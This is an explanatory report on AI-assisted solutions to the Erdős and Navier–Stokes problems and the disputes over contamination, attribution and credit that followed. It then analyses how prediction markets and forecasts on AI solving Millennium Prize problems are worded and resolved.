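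Human mathematicians nearly always use known techniques, so a rule against known techniques would disqualify almost everyone. Most disputes are about answers that closely resemble a published proof. In First Proof's June exam, for example, three systems adapted a published Möbius band proof. Ruth and Sam's rule, which excludes any proof whose main idea is already in print, would probably have disqualified those answers.

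### The Erdős problems that already had solutions

In October 2025 Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, was browsing Bloom's website of Erdős problems when he noticed that number 339 looked too easy to be still open. In the past he would have searched Google until he found a solution. This time he asked ChatGPT, which gave him a reference. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, then used it to find published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11, according to Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*

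This work was useful, and became embarrassing only when an OpenAI vice president credited GPT-5 with solving the ten problems. Bloom publicly corrected him. "Open" on the website meant only that Bloom himself did not know of a solution.

The error was easy to catch because ChatGPT had named the papers. If it had written out the proofs without citing a source, people would have had to search the literature and might have missed an obscure paper.

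Scientific American reported, based on a list that Tao started, that AI tools had helped get about 100 Erdős problems marked as solved by February 2026. Most of the help was literature search. In many other cases a model combined existing theorems, often in conversation with a mathematician, and in at least two it found an original proof with little human input. The total is accurate but combines cases with every level of contamination.

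### What the Navier–Stokes problem asks

In the Erdős cases, anyone could look up the papers. The dispute over the Navier–Stokes equations is harder to settle because it concerns unpublished drafts.

The equations apply Newton's second law to a fluid such as water or air. If u is the fluid's velocity and p its pressure, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u − νΔu + ∇p = f, with ∇ · u = 0.

The number ν is the viscosity, or internal friction, which smooths the motion out. The term (u · ∇)u describes how the flow carries itself along and can make the motion more violent. The force f comes from outside, for example a propeller, and the condition ∇ · u = 0 means the fluid is incompressible. The question is whether a flow that starts smooth can reach unlimited speed in a finite time, which mathematicians call a blowup. Real fluids are made of molecules and cannot do this, so the equations would stop describing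 them at a blowup.

The Navier–Stokes problem is one of the Millennium Prize problems. Its official description, by Charles Fefferman of Princeton University, allows four answers. Versions A and B require a proof that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth, either in unlimited space or in a space that repeats itself. Versions C and D require a proof that smoothness can break down, and they allow a smooth outside force. Someone could therefore solve the official problem without showing whether smoothness can break down when there is no outside force.

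C and D are difficult because the force must be smooth. Without that requirement, one could write down any flow that blows up, calculate the left-hand side of the equation and call the result the force, f. The equation would hold automatically, but the force would usually become infinite along with the flow.

### The route through the outside force

Diego Córdoba of the Institute for Mathematical Sciences in Madrid and his former student Luis Martínez-Zoroa, now at CUNEF University, saw a way to use the force, which Scientific American calls an "often-overlooked piece" of the problem. Tao (2026) sketches their strategy in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*. They start with a smooth flow and the force that produces it, then add small ripples of much higher frequency that emerge close to the blowup time. They repeat this infinitely many times,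 with ever finer ripples. If each layer of ripples nearly satisfies the equation by itself, it needs only a tiny extra force.

Harmless layers can add up to something infinite. If the layers have ripples with heights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, their total height is at most 1. But if the first layer has 4 ripples per meter, the second 16 and the third 64, the steepness of the layers grows in proportion to 2, 4, 8 and so on, without limit.

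By 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had used such layers to produce a blowup in the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity, but the combined force was not smooth. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu describe a similar limitation in the pair's theorem on flow through a porous material. In that theorem the force was smooth in space but only bounded in time, so it could change abruptly.

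Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic worked on closing this gap for about a year, using AI models from several companies, including OpenAI. Progress was slow until August 15, 2026, when they obtained a proof of blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth force. The proof was verified in Lean a week later. Buckmaster called the first AI-written version "the most horrendous I have ever read," according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The two began rewriting it before publishing anything.

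### OpenAI's 88-hour run

On September 1 OpenAI's researchers heard a rumor that somebody had solved two Millennium Prize problems. They had been training a new internal model since August 28 and decided to try it on all the open ones. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes what followed:

1. Separate groups of AI agents received different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some tried to prove versions A and B while others tried to prove C and D. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet.
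2. Nearly 100 agents, given an easier problem as a test, found a blowup in the Euler equations in about 50 hours. It needed no outside force at all.
3. OpenAI's staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising target. They moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler result.
4. The staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches, used the company's coding tool Codex to collect the best insights from each, and passed these on to the others.
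5. On September 5, about 88 hours after the start, a group of roughly 10,000 agents had a proof of version C. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to formalize and check it in Lean.

The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages about Navier–Stokes. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost of the computing at several million dollars.

The staff chose the targets and decided what the groups should share. According to the company, the insights they passed on came from the agents. If so, this was milder steering than Alpöge's choice of an approach to the Riemann hypothesis. It might still count as help under Ruth and Sam's strict rule, depending on how the staff decided which insights were useful.

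*Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* (OpenAI, 2026) contains the proof. For every positive viscosity, it constructs a smooth force that sets a resting fluid in motion and makes its speed grow without limit, while its total energy stays bounded. The flow is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches into a thin column. When the time left before the blowup falls 10,000-fold, the radius of the column's core falls 100-fold, its top speeds rise slightly more than 100-fold, and its volume falls almost a million-fold. The core's energy, which is proportional to volume times speed squared, therefore falls at least 75-fold.

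This vortex alone would need an infinite force in the ring around its core. The proof adds pulses there, small oscillations that grow by taking energy from the surrounding flow. The momentum they carry cancels the infinite part of the force, and the rest is smooth.

### Buckmaster's questions and OpenAI's answers

OpenAI contacted Buckmaster and Alpöge on September 6. The company says the rumor had led it to believe that they too had solved Navier–Stokes. It says it offered to release the results together and recognize their priority. They had solved the Euler problem with a smooth force, and had an unverified proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes. Quanta Magazine reported that the parties gave differing accounts of these conversations. Just before midnight on September 7, Buckmaster and Alpöge released three unpolished papers. OpenAI announced its proof about 12 hours later.

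Buckmaster was worried about Codex, where he and Alpöge had been "putting all our drafts for the whole of this project." He asked OpenAI whether its model had seen those sessions. The company's answers changed over the next few days, as Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* recounts:

- In conversation before the announcement, Buckmaster says, OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data. He asked again about training and got no answer.
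- On September 8 OpenAI wrote that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release. It added that it could not rule out, though it thought it unlikely, that de-identified data from their use of its products had helped improve its models.
- On the evening of September 9 it categorically denied to the New York Times that anything Buckmaster had typed into Codex in the previous two months could have affected the system, even through training.

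The third answer is much firmer than the second but covers less. Its two-month period goes back to early July, which includes the August 15 breakthrough but leaves out most of the year the pair spent on the project. It also mentions only Buckmaster's prompts in one product. Buckmaster said that he did not know whether OpenAI had used their data and that "I am not accusing anyone of anything."

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had been curious whether its model "could do it too" and that the approaches appeared to be different. Buckmaster disputes that they are different, according to Live Science. Each man seems partly right. OpenAI's proof and the older method of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa both use oscillations on ever finer scales and a smooth force to absorb what is left over. But OpenAI's proof is built around a single shrinking vortex, whereas the older method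 stacks layers.

### The proof without an outside force

On 20 November, Tao reported two further results, both heavily AI-assisted and formalized in Lean. Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had written a readable proof of blowup in the Euler equations with no outside force, and Alpöge and Buckmaster had a proof of the same result for Navier–Stokes. For Navier–Stokes, they found an approximate blowup numerically and then proved that an exact one lies nearby, an approach experts had expected to work. Tao thought that paper's general strategy was clear, but that it was not yet professionally written.

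Pagel points out that the new Navier–Stokes theorem is stronger than OpenAI's. It shows that a fluid can blow up without an external force. It should also settle the official problem by a second route, since a force of zero is smooth.

| Result | Found by | Announced |
|---|---|---|
| Euler, force not smooth | Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | by 2023 |
| Euler, smooth force | Alpöge and Buckmaster | September 7, 2026 |
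| Euler, no force | OpenAI | September 8, 2026 |
| Navier–Stokes, smooth force | OpenAI | September 8, 2026 |
| Euler, no force, readable proof | Alpöge, Buckmaster and Coiculescu | November 20, 2026 |
| Navier–Stokes, no force | Alpöge and Buckmaster | November 20, 2026 |

### Four questions that need different evidence

The dispute over the September announcement involves at least four questions, though people who argued about it often treated them as one. Answering one question does little to answer the others.

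The easiest question to settle is whether the proof is correct. Lean has checked the steps, but people must still confirm that the formal statement matches version C of Fefferman's description. Outsiders can do both, as they did for the Riemann hypothesis. Fefferman said he was thrilled that somebody had solved the problem. But a formal proof would be just as valid if OpenAI had copied every idea in it, so its correctness doesn't settle the other three questions.

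The best evidence of whether private data leaked into OpenAI's model would be an independent auditor's search of its training data and that of every model whose output OpenAI used to train it. Searching for the pair's sentences might not be enough, because another model could have rewritten them. The auditor could also compare how well OpenAI's model predicts the pair's unpublished drafts with how well it predicts similar drafts it cannot have seen. Unusually good predictions of the pair's drafts would suggest that the model had learned from them.

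Even a leak would not put the case at the worst level of contamination, because Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts contained no proof of the full Navier–Stokes result. The model could at most have learned the closely related Euler proof and the trick for making the force smooth, so it would still have had to do a good deal of mathematics itself. A leak would nonetheless be a serious matter for the two mathematicians, because a company would have used their work without their agreement.

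OpenAI admits that a rumor prompted the whole effort. A rumor can be valuable even if it contains no mathematics. Suppose a company thinks a $5 million run has a 1% chance of solving a problem. The expected cost of a solution is $500 million, so the company will probably not try. If a rumor raises its estimate to 20%, the expected cost falls to $25 million. The rumor OpenAI describes was wrong, since nobody had yet solved two Millennium problems, but it could still have had this effect.

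A rumor that mentioned the method would be worse, because it would be a mathematical hint. Buckmaster found it suspicious that OpenAI's result used an outside force, an approach he thought almost nobody else was taking. OpenAI has an innocent explanation. It says it assigned agents to all four official versions of the problem, and two of those, C and D, allow a force. Dated internal messages from the first days of September would show what its staff had heard and when they began to favor C and D. To measure how much the hint helped, OpenAI could run the same model many times, with and without telling it that a solution with a smooth force exists. This would require a copy of the model saved before the proofs came out, and it would be expensive, at several million dollars a run.

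Priority for each theorem depends mostly on dates. OpenAI has conceded priority to Alpöge and Buckmaster for the Euler result with a smooth force, but it was the first to announce the Navier–Stokes result with a smooth force. It says it does not intend to claim the Millennium Prize. These distinctions may also matter to people who have bet on the Millennium problems.

Credit for the ideas is harder to divide. Fefferman called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. Quanta Magazine reports that both AI-assisted teams relied heavily on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work, but *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, in the version OpenAI released on September 8, cites neither of them in its 16 references. The agents could have read the published papers in their stored copy of the internet, and it might be possible to tell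 from the logs whether they did. Specialists could also compare the proofs step by step. The omission is hard to defend either way, because authors normally cite the closest earlier work even when they did not use it.

The byline on OpenAI's paper also doesn't show how much of the work humans did. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) called the solution a milestone in the history of mathematics. It also noted that OpenAI is the paper's only named author, although the company acknowledges that mathematicians and AI models produced it together.

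### Remedies and their limits

#### Private problems and frozen models

Keeping a problem and its solution private is the most direct protection against contamination, but it is easy to get wrong. Contestants in First Proof's February batch found a partial proof of Martin Hairer's problem online. It had once been on his website, he had overlooked it, and the Wayback Machine had kept a copy. The Codex dispute points to another danger, since mathematicians now do much of their private work in products owned by the companies they might want to test. First Proof later addressed this with a rule against discussing problems with AI systems that keep data. Such a rule can't help with a famous open problem, because there is no solution to hide and hundreds of people may be sharing ideas about it with chatbots.

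Alternatively, a tester can freeze the model by saving a copy on a known date, then cut off its internet access and give it problems that people solved only later. The copy cannot have learned those solutions from public sources. By contrast, OpenAI replaced the agents' model with a further trained version partway through the run in September. FrontierMath Erdős comes closer to this method because it cuts off internet access, but the models' training data is recent.

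Freezing a model also does not remove private drafts that entered its training data before the freeze date, or stop people from passing on what they learned afterward. If OpenAI had frozen its model on August 28, the rumor of September 1 would still have reached the staff who chose the problems.

#### Logs and referees

Published logs would show what people told the agents and which papers the agents opened. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts, which is a good start. But reading the 2.7 million Navier–Stokes messages at ten seconds each would take 7,500 hours, nearly four years of full-time work, so outsiders would have to rely on searches or another AI to check the rest of the record. Logs also begin when the run begins, so they can't show what the model learned in training, which is what Buckmaster asked about.

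Referees can judge attribution without access to a company's records. First Proof's reviewers scored attribution separately in October, and a specialist in fluid equations would surely have asked OpenAI to cite Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Such scores give developers a reason to improve their models' citations. But referees compare a proof with the literature they know, so they would be unlikely to recognize an idea from an unpublished draft. They also can't tell whether a model took an idea from a paper or found it independently. This may not matter much for assigning credit, since the earlier author deserves a citation either way, but it matters a lot for measuring what the AI can do.

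#### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians had started writing rules for such cases before this one arose. About 60 people from ten countries met at Leiden University in September 2025, and a smaller group spent the next eight months drafting the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026). One drafter told Sloman that he had never seen so much debate over such a short text. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

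The declaration's main rules on credit are for individual mathematicians. They should include a section in each paper on the tools and computing they used, remain responsible for correctness and citations, and credit only people, never AI systems. They should also actively look for the sources behind an AI's ideas, and state in the paper when they can't attribute an idea properly. The declaration adds that press releases and blog posts cannot replace peer review.

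By these standards, OpenAI's announcement reported its computing well, giving the numbers of agents, messages and tokens, but it did badly on attribution and on naming the people responsible. Alpöge and Buckmaster named their AI tools and gave Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa generous credit, although they too released results before the papers were ready.

The declaration is voluntary, and its drafters acknowledge that mathematicians have no recognized role in companies' decisions. They call on mathematicians who work with industry to follow the same standards as everyone else, but a company that ignores those standards loses only some goodwill. The drafters oppose using authors' material as training data without consent, but that passage is about licenses and publishing agreements, and it is unclear whether it covers drafts typed into a coding tool. They also don't ask companies to disclose what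 they trained a model on, so OpenAI could follow every rule in the declaration without answering Buckmaster's question.

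## Prediction markets, surveys and the wording of bets

A bet on an AI proof has to resolve as yes or no, even if mathematicians go on arguing for years over who deserves credit. Its resolution criteria, the written rules that decide who has won, must therefore say in advance how much help the AI may have and who judges the proof. Forecasters wrote many such rules for the Millennium Prize problems before AI had solved any of them. These rules differ so much that the same proof can resolve one bet as yes and another as no.

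Most of these questions appeared on Metaculus, Manifold, Kalshi or Polymarket. On Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts for real money, and the contracts pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays $1 and trades at 31 cents, its traders treat the event as about 31% likely.

### Forecasts before the proofs

Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) asks when such a system will settle a Millennium problem "and have its proof or disproof published in a peer-reviewed mathematics journal." In February 2025, the question had 14 forecasters. Their median was December 2033, and together they gave a 39% chance of success before 2030. By July, there were 16 forecasters, the median had moved to July 2036, and the chance of success before 2030 had dropped to 28%. Two or three newcomers can shift the median of such a small group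 by years, so the change is weak evidence that anyone had become more pessimistic.

*Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020) is a simpler question that drew more people. In November 2025, its 230 Metaculus forecasters put the chance at 38%. On related questions at that time, the median date was September 2031 for the next solution to any Millennium problem and December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof ten months after these forecasts.

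Forecasts of when the Riemann hypothesis would be settled had moved earlier by the time Alpöge announced his proof, but they were still far too late. Mowshowitz reports that Metaculus had projected a date in the 2040s as recently as July 2026, and 2035 just before the announcement. Forecasters did better on whether the hypothesis was true. On Metaculus' *Will the Riemann Hypothesis be proved true*, 63 forecasters had given a 92% chance that it would turn out to be true if anyone settled it by 2100.

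Manifold's traders were less pessimistic about dates, but they disagreed with one another. In July 2025, *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* stood at 31%. *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* also gave 31% for 2025 to 2029, while a second market with the same title gave 55% for the same years. Betting yes at 31% and no at 55% would have cost 76 for a sure return of 100, provided both markets resolved the same way. The gap persisted because hardly anyone was trading. The second market had attracted 46 people and a small amount of play money.

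Traders in one tiny Manifold market predicted the form of the Riemann result quite well. *Will a Human or AI model solve the Riemann hypothesis by 2028?* offered separate answers for a human, an AI model and a collaboration between the two. In February 2026 its 16 traders gave a 75% chance of no proof in time, but put about four-fifths of the remaining probability on a collaboration.

A few people overestimated AI's progress. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium problem in 2025, but none did.

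### How the Clay Mathematics Institute awards a prize

Several markets leave the verdict to the Clay Mathematics Institute. This seems a safe choice, because the institute is independent and its announcements are public. But its procedure is slow by design. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2018) set out these steps:

1. A refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute publishes a complete solution. The institute can relax this condition if experts advise that a solution is likely to be correct.
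2. At least two years pass, during which mathematicians examine the solution.
3. The institute decides whether mathematicians around the world generally accept it. Articles, conferences and awards can all count as evidence.
4. If the institute thinks the solution merits detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including at least two experts in the area.
5. The institute decides whether to award a prize, and to whom.

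The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems* still require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance. On December 4, 2026, two weeks after Alpöge's announcement, the institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) acknowledged that the rules came from a time when formal verification was far less developed, but defended their principles, which concern both correctness and "the broad acceptance that flows from understanding." Although a Lean proof can establish correctness in a day, it can't produce that acceptance.

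The waiting period makes some bets almost impossible to win. Solflare's *When will the next Millennium Prize be awarded?* carries a Kalshi market that pays out only if the institute announces an award. In June 2026 it showed these prices:

| Clay announces an award before | Price | Latest publication date under the two-year rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 3% | end of 2024 |
| 2028 | 13% | end of 2025 |
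| 2029 | 33% | end of 2026 |
| 2030 | 38% | end of 2027 |
| 2035 | 58% | end of 2032 |

By June 2026, the publication deadlines for the first two contracts had passed without a generally accepted solution in any journal, but traders were still paying 13 cents for an award before 2028. The institute has sole discretion to change its rules, so the chance wasn't zero, but 13% looks far too high. The jump from 13% to 33% is also odd, because it implies a 20% chance of an award during 2028, which would normally require a journal to publish a solution by the end of 2026.

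The same arithmetic applies to the Riemann hypothesis. If somebody turns the Lean code into an article and a journal publishes it in June 2028, the institute could award the prize in June 2030 at the earliest. Anyone who bet on an award before 2030 would lose, even though everyone would have known for more than three years that the theorem was true.

Disputes over credit could further delay an award or prevent one. The institute can divide a prize among several people, and it pays special attention to whether a solution depends crucially on insights that others published earlier. It may include those authors in the award. If the institute recognizes a Navier–Stokes solution, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa are obvious candidates to share it. If it can't decide who deserves credit, it may award nothing, and it will reconsider only after new information emerges and another two years have passed.

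OpenAI's promise not to claim the Navier–Stokes prize may matter less than it sounds, because the Clay Mathematics Institute does not accept submissions for Millennium Prizes and monitors the literature itself. The institute also has a second solution to consider, Alpöge and Buckmaster's later proof without an outside force.

### Two proofs under five sets of rules

To compare the rules, suppose that journals publish OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and a readable version of Alpöge and Claude's Riemann proof in June 2028. Suppose also that mathematicians accept both and that the Clay Mathematics Institute awards both prizes in July 2030. The table applies the written criteria of five questions to these events.

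| Question | Main conditions | Navier–Stokes | Riemann |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, events of 2026 | A problem is solved in 2026 with some AI assistance | Yes | Yes |
| Manifold, before 2032 | AI is the principal solver; journal publication and general acceptance | Probably yes | Disputed |
| Manifold, before 2030 | AI produces the whole argument, with no new mathematical insights from people; journal publication | Probably yes | No |
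| Metaculus | AI operates independently; journal publication | Disputed | No |
| Kalshi, before 2035 | Clay awards a prize for a positive proof | Disputed | Yes |

#### Human help

Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* has the loosest rule. It requires only that somebody solve a problem "involving some AI assistance," and both results clearly qualify. The market's creator resolves doubtful cases personally and plans to settle all the questions around January 1, 2027, so these traders won't have to wait for journal publication.

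Manifold's *Will some Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI before 2032?* is harder to settle because it requires that people credit the AI as the principal solver, "not merely as a tool assisting human mathematicians." Alpöge says Claude "far outpaced" him near the end, but he chose the approach, and honest judges could disagree about which contribution was the main one. The word "credited" is also a problem, because leading journals don't accept AI systems as authors and, under the Leiden Declaration, mathematicians should credit only people. An AI could do nearly all the work and still not receive the credit the rule seems to require.

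The rules of the 2030 market are clearer about the mathematics. People may design, train and prompt the model, but "no new mathematical insights may be added by people." Alpöge's choice of approach was such an insight, so the Riemann proof does not qualify. The Navier–Stokes proof probably qualifies if OpenAI's logs show that the insights its staff passed on came from the agents. A trader could still object that OpenAI's own paper, as the European Mathematical Society noted, describes the result as joint work by mathematicians and AI models.

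This market would accept "an officially accepted CMI submission" in place of a journal article. The Clay Mathematics Institute (CMI) does not take submissions, so the rule leaves only the journal route, presumably by accident.

Metaculus requires a system "operating independently," and the Navier–Stokes run may or may not qualify. No person seems to have supplied a step of the proof, but people chose the target and decided which findings to share. The Riemann case is easier to judge because Alpöge supplied mathematical ideas, so the AI was not independent on any ordinary reading.

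Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2035?* has an even stricter rule, which excludes any human assistance during the solution process. One trader asked what would happen if AI clearly played a major role but the prize went to the person who used it, and was told that a human could not provide any part of the solution. The Riemann case later matched this scenario almost exactly, so the most famous AI-assisted proof so far would not count in that market.

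#### Proof and disproof

Kalshi's rules say that a solution must be a positive proof of the problem as originally stated, "not a counterexample or disproof." This suits the Riemann hypothesis but fits the Navier–Stokes problem badly, because Fefferman's official description allows an answer in either direction. The Clay Mathematics Institute would evaluate both by the same procedure and could pay the full prize for either.

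OpenAI proved version C, in which smoothness breaks down. It describes versions A and B as forms that would result in a proof, and C and D as forms that "would result in a disproof." A Kalshi trader who had bet no could quote that description. A trader who had bet yes could reply that OpenAI proved one of the four original statements. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* quotes the company as saying that it resolved the problem "by establishing statement 'C' (and also 'D')". Both traders have a reasonable case, and the rules do not settle which one is right.

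The restriction could also matter for other problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute could award the full $1 million for a counterexample to the Hodge conjecture, another of the seven, if it thought the counterexample effectively resolved the problem. If an AI found that counterexample, Kalshi's contract would not pay out, even though the AI would have settled a famous mathematical question.

#### Who was first, and who wrote it down

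A bet can resolve without telling people what they want to know. The Manifold question *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* resolves to no if another organization publishes a valid proof first. Alpöge works for Anthropic, so the answer should be no, even though an AI contributed much of the proof. A reader who saw only that answer might conclude that AI had failed.

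Manifold's *Will an AI model write the proof to the Riemann Hypothesis* asked whether an AI would "write" the proof by the end of 2025. An AI that merely copied out a human's proof would have counted, even though that is the worst possible case of contamination.

### The questions that have resolved

Most of the resolved questions are the easy ones, with deadlines in 2025. A Manifold market would have resolved to yes if at least two reputable papers had shown, by the end of June that year, that an AI was the primary solver of a Millennium problem. No such papers appeared, so it resolved to no. In January 2025, the 75 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems* had put the chance of a solution before July at 0.8%.

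Struct's *Will a Millennium Prize Problem be solved before the end of 2025* reproduces the rules of a Polymarket contract on which 228 people traded about $50,000. The contract also resolved to no, as Orrery's *Resolution Risk* confirms. It would have resolved to yes if the Clay Mathematics Institute had announced a prize "or otherwise that any one of these problems has been solved." The second condition sounds like a sensible way to avoid the two-year wait.

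If the contract had run for another year, that half would have caused a dispute. The Clay Mathematics Institute called Alpöge's announcement that somebody had found and formally verified a proof "a moment of enormous historic significance," which people who had bet yes would have taken as recognition of a solution. But the institute attributed the announcement to Alpöge and added that the journey to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" would be arduous, so people who had bet no would have said it was still waiting for a solution. The second reading seems closer to the text, but it would be strange to call the problem unsolved while independent proof checkers were accepting the solution.

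Neither result had appeared in a journal by early December, so the questions that require journal publication do not yet qualify for a yes under their rules. Some of these questions may stay open for years at a low price, although the mathematics is finished.

### Why the forecasts were late

Old forecasts are part of the explanation. Many people answer a question once and never return, as Mowshowitz points out in defense of the Metaculus figures. Suppose 21 people forecast the date of a proof. Ten follow the news and change their answers to 2028, while the other 11 leave theirs at 2045. The median is still 2045. If just one of the 11 then switches to 2028, the median falls to 2028. Metaculus gives newer forecasts more weight, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it when few people return.

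Low trading volume has a similar effect on markets. Octagon AI (2026), a machine-written market analysis, reports that only 5,537 contracts had changed hands in Kalshi's market on the next Clay prize, which at $1 each could have paid out at most $5,537. The price for an award before 2035 jumped from 49% to 74% on February 2, 2026, and fell to 58% two days later. The analysis links the jump to an article by Stephen Wolfram on P versus NP, but this is guesswork. Wolfram had said that his article would not resolve the problem, and a single enthusiastic buyer could explain the jump equally well.

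A well-informed trader also has little reason to correct a low price on a distant event. If a contract costs 60 cents and will almost certainly pay $1 in eight years, the return is a modest 6.6% or so a year, and the buyer could still lose the whole stake in a dispute over the rules. The incentive is even weaker in a play-money market.

Institutional delay accounts for some of the late dates. A forecaster who expected an independent AI solution in 2030 might reasonably have answered 2032 on Metaculus, to allow for refereeing, and 2034 for a Clay award, without changing their view of what AI could do.

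But rules about journals don't explain everything. Even after allowing for stale forecasts, Mowshowitz thinks forecasters expected the Riemann proof somewhat before 2035, but nowhere near 2026. AI did no better in an exchange shared by the forecaster Peter Wildeford, in which Claude put the chance of a proof within a 40-day window at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated." Claude later said its biggest mistake was not considering why somebody would ask, since people seldom ask about a 40-day window unless something may already have happened.

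#### Questions about ability alone

Surveys can avoid the delay by asking when AI will be able to do something, rather than when an institution will confirm it. In 2016 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers about many tasks, one of which was to routinely and autonomously come up with and prove theorems fit for a top mathematics journal. The survey counted a task as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year. The median forecast for the theorem task was about 43 years, or around 2060.

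That question involved no journal queue or waiting period, yet its median was later than nearly all of the Metaculus dates, so the researchers must have underestimated the technology itself. How badly they underestimated it depends on the part of the task. By October 2026 OpenAI's model was proving publishable theorems in bulk, more than 30 years early. There was less evidence that AI could come up with theorems worth proving, since people had posed nearly all the problems it solved that year.

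Gary Marcus, who doubted the importance of OpenAI's August results, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, have a bet that also concerns ability. At the end of 2024 they listed ten tasks, and Brundage wins if a panel of judges agrees that AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. The purely mathematical task is to convert arbitrary proofs from the literature, written in ordinary language, into a symbolic form that a computer can verify.

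This item tests whether an AI can formalize existing proofs, not whether it can discover new ones. An AI could pass without proving anything new, and one that found brilliant proofs would fail if it could not formalize other people's. Claude's eleven-day formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem is strong evidence for Brundage on this item. Marcus could still object that the wording requires "arbitrary" proofs, and one famous success doesn't show that AI can formalize any proof a judge might pick. A fair test would draw 50 published proofs at random and give the system a fixed budget for each.

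Another item on the list is making scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize with little or no human involvement. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, so the judges would first have to decide whether a mathematical result can count, and then how much Alpöge's involvement matters. The markets in the table above also differ on that second question.

### What a price can and cannot show

A market price estimates the chance that a contract will pay out, which depends on more than an AI's ability. A typical question about AI and the Millennium problems requires that, before the deadline, an AI find a proof, a journal publish it, and a judge accept that people did not help too much. Suppose a trader gives the first step an 80% chance and each later step a 50% chance if the earlier ones happen. The trader should then pay 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 20 cents for a contract that pays $1. Anyone who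 read that price as the chance of an AI finding a proof would underestimate the trader's figure by a factor of four.

The error can grow after an AI succeeds. Once an AI has produced a verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the first of the three chances is 100%, and any remaining doubt in the price is about journals and judges. A price of 30% would then not measure whether AI can prove the theorem.

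Sudden changes in price are more informative, but they often show that traders are reacting to news rather than to their own examination of the mathematics. Patrick McKenzie, quoted by Mowshowitz, noticed that the chance of somebody resolving P versus NP before 2028 had risen from 5% to above 50% in a week on Kalshi, a real-money market. AI-assisted proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP had appeared that week, though neither result settles P versus NP. The traders were treating two successes on hard problems as evidence about a third, which is reasonable in principle, but it is hard to say whether they should have moved to 15% or to 50%.

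Mowshowitz called the move an overreaction, though he thought 5% had been too low. He also thought Kalshi's 16% for a verified answer within the remaining 37 days of 2026 was too high, and the prices for 2029, 2030 and 2035 were too low to make sense. A solution before 2028 is also a solution before 2035, so the later contract should never be cheaper, and it should cost noticeably more if there is a real chance of a solution in between. Prices that break this rule can't all reflect careful judgments about what AI will be able to do.

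McKenzie said he had not traded because he did not think he had a better "whisper network" than the typical buyer. The people who know most about unreleased models work at the companies that build them, and Kalshi's rules for the Clay prize market bar anyone with material non-public information from trading. If insiders obey such rules, the price will lag behind what they know. If they trade anyway, a jump in the price may mean that a proof exists, but outsiders can't distinguish it from a jump caused by a false rumor like the one that set off OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run.

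Markets would measure AI's ability better if they split the question into separate contracts. For P versus NP, one contract could resolve yes if anyone releases a formal proof, in either direction, that two independent checkers accept. A second, conditional on such a proof, could resolve yes if three named mathematicians with access to the full logs agree that no person supplied a mathematical idea. A third could resolve yes if the Clay Mathematics Institute awards the prize by a certain date. The first would resolve within days of a proof, and a low price on the third would no longer look like doubt about what AI can do.
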